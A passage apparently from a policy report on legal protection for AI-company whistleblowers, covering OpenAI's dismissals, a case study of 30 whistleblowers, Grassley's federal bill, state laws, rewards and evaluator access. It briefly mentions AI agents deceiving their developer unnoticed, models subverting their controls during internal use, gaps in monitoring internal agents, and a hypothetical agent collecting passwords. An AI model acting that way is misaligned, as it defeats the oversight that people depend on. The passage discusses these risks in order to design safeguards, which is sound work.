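Outsiders could also learn something about internal use from a lawsuit. The company might have to hand over messages in which managers discussed the employee's warning, and the managers might have to testify about what they did in response. If the researchers sued OpenAI, for example, the public might learn what they had told executives about monitoring Astra. But a judge can seal trade secrets, and the case might never reach open court if the employee's contract requires private arbitration. The parties could also settle and keep the terms confidential,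 which might be the best result for an employee who has lost her income, even if the public learns nothing.

### Whether fear keeps staff quiet

In 2026, many people at AI companies criticised them despite any fear of retaliation. More than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a June 2024 letter calling for a right to warn the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter asking for AI development to slow down. The dismissed researchers say that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Wang estimated that the signatories made up 8–10% of the staff of all the leading companies, though she called this a guess.

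Wang signed the letter. Even if Korbak and Balesni also signed, and OpenAI dismissed all three for it, more than 99% of the OpenAI employees who signed would not have been dismissed for doing so. Balesni also wrote publicly, while still at the company, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. When employees say such things under their own names, it's hard to describe their workplace as one where nobody dares to speak.

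But the signatories mostly shared opinions. Someone who signs a call to slow AI development doesn't reveal how many agents her company runs, or that its monitor failed in June. Signatories are also protected by their numbers, because a company can't easily dismiss 394 people for signing the same statement. An engineer who reports a skipped test has less protection, since she may be one of only four people who knew about it. So the petition is good evidence that staff can express worry, but much weaker evidence that they feel safe reporting facts about internal use.

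It also dates from before the dismissals, so it can't show how they affected the people who stayed. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is probably well placed to hear this, but he is a party to the dispute, and he doesn't say how many colleagues told him. In an October post, thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI hadn't commented on the dismissals. They might be afraid, or not know enough to have a view. OpenAI's claim that its staff debate safety in a spirited and critical way every day is also hard to verify.

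In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking up felt risky. That suggests fear was common before October, but it doesn't show how often people feared dismissal rather than an awkward conversation. The two OpenAI employees who spoke up warned executives about poor monitoring, but according to the House Democrats' account, managers heard the warning and put the release schedule first, so the danger remained.

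If the dismissals make staff more cautious, they will probably be most cautious about contact with outside evaluators, because two of the three researchers say OpenAI cited such contact. The researchers feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will get access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

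Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

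Apollo will study whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use, but it can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

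OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Some control over these conversations is reasonable, because the assessors will see valuable secrets. But an engineer who isn't on the approved list can't use this route to tell Apollo about a skipped test without OpenAI finding out.

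## What would make insiders more likely to report?

An engineer who knows that her company skipped a test might keep quiet because she fears for her job or doubts that anyone would act on her report. Few AI employees have publicly reported facts about internal use, so there is little direct evidence of what would lead more of them to report. Researchers and lawmakers mostly rely on evidence from other industries.

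### Thirty famous whistleblowers

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they typically spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the whistleblower's motives. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range. For example, 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so they put the rate at 57–67%.

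| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| A moral motive, perhaps among others | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Hope of financial gain | 27% |
| An attempt to stay anonymous | 13% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Fear of losing social standing | 47–77% |
| Actual retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |

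Money seems to have mattered less than conscience to these 30 people, but only four of them used a legal procedure that could have paid them. The study therefore can't show how many people would respond to a reward.

The low figure for anonymity is also misleading because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become famous enough to appear on such a list. All four people who sought anonymity had it at first, but two later lost it.

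Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This might mean that internal channels usually fail, or that when an internal report works, the problem gets fixed and nobody hears about it.

The study's biggest limitation is that everyone in it reported. At least 13 of the 30 did so despite fearing retaliation, but the study doesn't include people who stayed quiet out of fear. To learn why some people report and others don't, researchers would need to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for such colleagues but found too little about them to publish as data. Their case for rewards therefore rests partly on other research, including Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report.

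### Does fraud resemble unsafe AI use?

Campaigners often cite whistleblowers' record of exposing fraud. Ganz and Koch write that 40% of fraud in other industries comes to light through whistleblower protections and 16.5% through internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article by Katyal, "Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", and don't name the survey that counted the cases.

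The ranking is probably right, since the 2007 report that Cortese and colleagues cite gave similar figures. But Ganz and Koch don't say whether the 40% includes tips from customers and suppliers, who have no job at the company to lose. The figure can only cover detected fraud, because nobody can count the fraud that stayed hidden. It also doesn't show how much legal protection contributed, because some tipsters would have spoken up without it.

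Fraud also differs from unsafe AI use in that at least one person at the company always knows about it, because somebody has to commit it. In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. When an AI agent deceives its developer, it's possible that no human knows.

Timing matters too. In 80% of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and where its end date was known, it typically lasted about three years, so someone who took a year to decide whether to report could often still help to stop it. An AI employee who waited that long might be describing a model that her company had already replaced.

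The comparison with fraud is closer when managers are hiding something. If a company lies to OES by claiming to monitor all its agents, an employee who has seen the real figures can expose the lie much as she could expose false accounts. The fraud figures are therefore reasonable evidence that insiders can uncover false statements about internal use, but weak evidence that they would catch a model misbehaving.

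### A federal bill for AI insiders

Congress is considering a bill that would protect AI insiders throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- A lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.
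- A violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI.
- A "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Insiders would only need to reasonably believe that they were reporting one of these. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a manager, or a colleague who they reasonably believed could deal with the problem.

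The bill covers more harms and more people than SB 53. It sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries, so an employee who thinks an agent could injure 20 people wouldn't have to show that it might injure 51. It also covers the freelance red-teamers whom SB 53 leaves out. The bill has included contractors from the start, although *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says a later version added them.

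Outside evaluators would gain less from the bill, which defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. METR pays its own staff, so the bill would protect them if METR retaliated, but it wouldn't clearly stop OpenAI from ending METR's access.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. The bill's wording is narrower because it also requires the employer to have failed to respond appropriately. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that an internal agent is collecting passwords, and writes to a regulator on Tuesday. She would have to explain why she believed the company had already failed to respond. Her case would be much stronger if she had told her manager first and he had done nothing for two weeks. But her first message to the manager might not be protected, because nobody would have had a chance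 to respond yet. A court might read the bill more generously, but Congress could avoid the problem by protecting warnings about a danger whether or not the employer has failed to respond.

The bill counts only violations of federal law, so a company's breach of its SB 53 framework wouldn't qualify by itself. California's section 1102.5 already covers reports of such breaches, and the bill wouldn't displace it.

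An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, and hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer couldn't use a contract to take away these rights or to force her into private arbitration first, so the public would be more likely to learn what the company had done.

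The bill doesn't mention shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. Suppose an engineer on that pay, half of it in shares, is out of work for a year. She would get about $1.1 million if the court counts the shares as lost pay and doubles everything, but about $840,000 if it doubles only her salary and compensates her once for the shares. Ganz and Koch think existing case law probably lets employees recover lost equity, but they want legislators to say so explicitly.

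The bill also doesn't fine companies for retaliation, require them to set up an anonymous channel, or make any agency responsible for acting on reports. AIWI judges that the bill already meets most of what good whistleblower law requires, but suggests amendments on penalties, remedies, reporting channels, and the range of people and subjects covered.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. This evidently failed, because Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal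 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending.

The proposal doesn't appear to have become law by early December, when Congress was still negotiating the defence bill. If neither bill brings the protections into law before the new Congress starts in January, sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That needn't hurt the proposal, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats. President Trump may be a bigger obstacle. In September he suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026). He might see a law about retaliation differently.

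### New York, Illinois and the risk that Congress overrides the states

New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower clause as of January 2026, but employees in the state may not need one. New York's general whistleblower law already protects people in any industry who warn of dangers well short of a catastrophe. An engineer in a New York office would be protected if she warned the state about an AI agent that might kill 20 people, even if her company had broken no law, but a colleague in San Francisco who gave the same warning would not be.

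Illinois also has a law on the most capable AI models, SB 315. Employees there don't depend on that law alone, because the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since January 2025. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that protects more than reports of legal violations, but Ganz and Koch's guide is more accurate in saying that "a few states" have the broader standard.

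Congress could change the law in all three states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, but leave in place state rules on how people use AI and general laws such as those on consumer protection. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that came out of the draft, would require developers to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review.

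Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive, because it is a general employment law that doesn't regulate how anyone builds a model. It also protects reports of federal violations, so if Congress replaced SB 53's duties with similar federal ones, an engineer could report a breach of those instead. If Congress removed the duties without replacing them, she would keep her protection but have much less to report. Transparency International U.S. (2025) similarly argues that Grassley's bill can fulfil its potential only if meaningful AI laws exist.

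SB 53's protection for covered employees who warn of a catastrophe is more vulnerable to federal preemption because it applies only to companies that build the largest models. California could argue that the protection regulates employment, not AI development, but whether that argument succeeded would depend on the final wording of the federal law. Congress might also decide that the state's protection is unnecessary, because the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections.

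The threat to SB 53 had eased somewhat by December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. A company could still argue, for example, that SB 53 is less strict because it leaves out contractors, even though it requires an anonymous channel.

Senators have been negotiating a different package. Reuters reported that it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks but let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If companies had a legal duty to take such steps, an engineer who knew that hundreds of agents ran without monitoring might be able to report a violation even if her company had never promised to monitor them. She would still have to guess what counted as "reasonable". Reuters could not establish what the term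 would mean.

### Paying people who report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty that results from their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, with a higher percentage if the penalties are too small for that share to make up for the careers people might lose.

California's penalties are too small to fund a reward that would offset what an insider could lose by reporting. A company that breaks SB 53 pays at most $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. That is less than a year's salary for an engineer earning $400,000, and it would replace only a fifth of $1.5 million in unvested shares. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover up to €600 million, so a 10% reward, if the EU offered one, could reach €60 million.

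Financial rewards would help employees who keep quiet because they can't afford to lose their jobs. Unlike damages, a reward wouldn't depend on proving why the company dismissed someone. But a reward that depends on a penalty pays nothing for a warning that prevents a violation, or for one about a danger that breaks no law. It could tempt someone to wait while a small violation grew, because a larger penalty would bring a larger reward. It would also give employees a reason to copy as many documents as possible, including details of security weaknesses that a thief could use.

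Beri and Baker discuss two other objections to rewards. The first is that rewards might attract false reports. They argue that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as officials reject them, but if such reports often succeeded, companies would expect fines whether or not they obeyed the law. The second is that rewards might weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results. Beri and Baker still think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but they suggest introducing rewards gradually, because companies might cite a very generous scheme as a reason to resist audits.

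### An office that can act on a report

At least 40% of the whistleblowers in the study doubted that anyone would act. A specialist office could reduce that doubt if it had the staff to read reports and the power to investigate them. Beri and Baker propose one for the whole AI industry. People could report through a lawyer or an anonymous website, and the office would help them work out whether they had reasonable cause to believe a company had broken the law. This could help a researcher who has found something odd in an agent's logs but can't tell whether it matters legally.

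They also think the office should advise people in distress. They cite another study, of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, in which half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Someone in that state may easily tell the wrong agency or forget to keep evidence.

Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI reports to have technical experts available, acknowledge reports within a set period and publish anonymised figures on what happened to them. California's system falls short because the attorney general doesn't have to tell whistleblowers what he did with their reports.

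The main cost is staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Critics say only 30 to 50 employees sift its tips, which would mean about 500 to 830 tips per employee each year. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, but each could take much longer to check, and the office would have to compete for experts with companies that pay engineers half a million dollars a year. The office would also hold evidence about several companies' unreleased models in one place, so a break-in there could do more damage than a leak from any single company.

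### Protecting more people and more warnings

Extending SB 53 to contractors and evaluators would protect some of the people who are best placed to find dangers but now have the least protection. Ganz and Koch would include organisations that assess or manage critical risks, as well as their staff. They also suggest that laws protect "persons" and not just "individuals", because in American law a person can be an organisation. An evaluator such as METR could then bring a claim itself if a developer cut off its access in response to a report.

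Wider protection would let more people pass on trade secrets without punishment, but legislators can limit the damage by protecting only reports to authorities that must keep them confidential. Evaluators pose a harder problem because companies mostly give them access voluntarily. If ending an evaluator's access after a report could lead to a lawsuit, a company might not grant access in the first place. Legal protection for evaluators would therefore work best alongside a legal duty to give them access.

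Many AI employees in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa. If the company fires them, they may have to leave the country before their case comes to court. Ganz and Koch propose letting them stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened. This wouldn't require companies to reveal any more secrets, though officials would have to examine the evidence early.

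Other proposals would make retaliation riskier for the company. Ganz and Koch propose presuming that any dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, setting fines as a share of revenue, and making managers who retaliate criminally liable. A fine of 0.1% of revenue would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $20 million, while California's current maximum is $10,000 for each act of retaliation. But managers who risked prosecution might hesitate to dismiss someone who really had stolen secrets, especially within 90 days of a report.

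California could also lower its harm threshold by adopting New York's standard. Employees would then not have to guess whether a danger could kill 20 people or 60. The attorney general would probably receive more reports, some of them weak, though employees would still need reasonable cause. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe.

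A lower threshold is more likely to expose sensitive information if the law also allows many recipients. Under Grassley's bill, an employee could describe a weakness in a company's security to any member of Congress, and the bill has no rules on how the member's office must protect that information. If the description leaked before the company fixed the weakness, it could help someone steal the model. Congress could reduce this risk by adding a secure channel for technical details.

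### Talking to evaluators and colleagues

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect an OpenAI employee who told evaluators like METR or Apollo about a skipped test. Ganz and Koch don't list evaluators among the recipients of protected reports either, and they advise against protecting public disclosures because American law has no precedent for doing so.

A right to talk to evaluators would address the concern that an official may not understand a technical report or know what is normal inside the company. An evaluator who has already studied the monitoring system could quickly tell whether a missing log was serious. The right might also reassure staff who, since the October dismissals, no longer know which conversations could get them fired.

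A right for employees to report to outside evaluators would put trade secrets at greater risk than most of the other proposals. METR has worked with several rival developers, and even an honest evaluator could reveal one company's methods to another by asking a well-informed question. Lawmakers could limit the right to evaluators that the company has already given access and that have signed confidentiality agreements. They could also let employees approach an evaluator without telling the company, but forbid them to share model weights or instructions for defeating the company's security.

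Employees could also organise, for example by electing representatives to receive concerns from different teams. The representatives could then recognise a danger that no single team could see and raise it on behalf of the whole staff, which would make it harder for the company to single out one person. This might help people who fear losing their colleagues' respect, a worry for at least 47% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied.

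Representatives would then know many of the secrets that companies protect by restricting access to teams, so a spy would have good reason to become one. SB 53 also might not protect a covered employee who warned a representative of a catastrophe, because it protects warnings to only some colleagues. A company could fix the legal problem without a new law by letting staff elect someone from its safety team and giving that person the authority to investigate.
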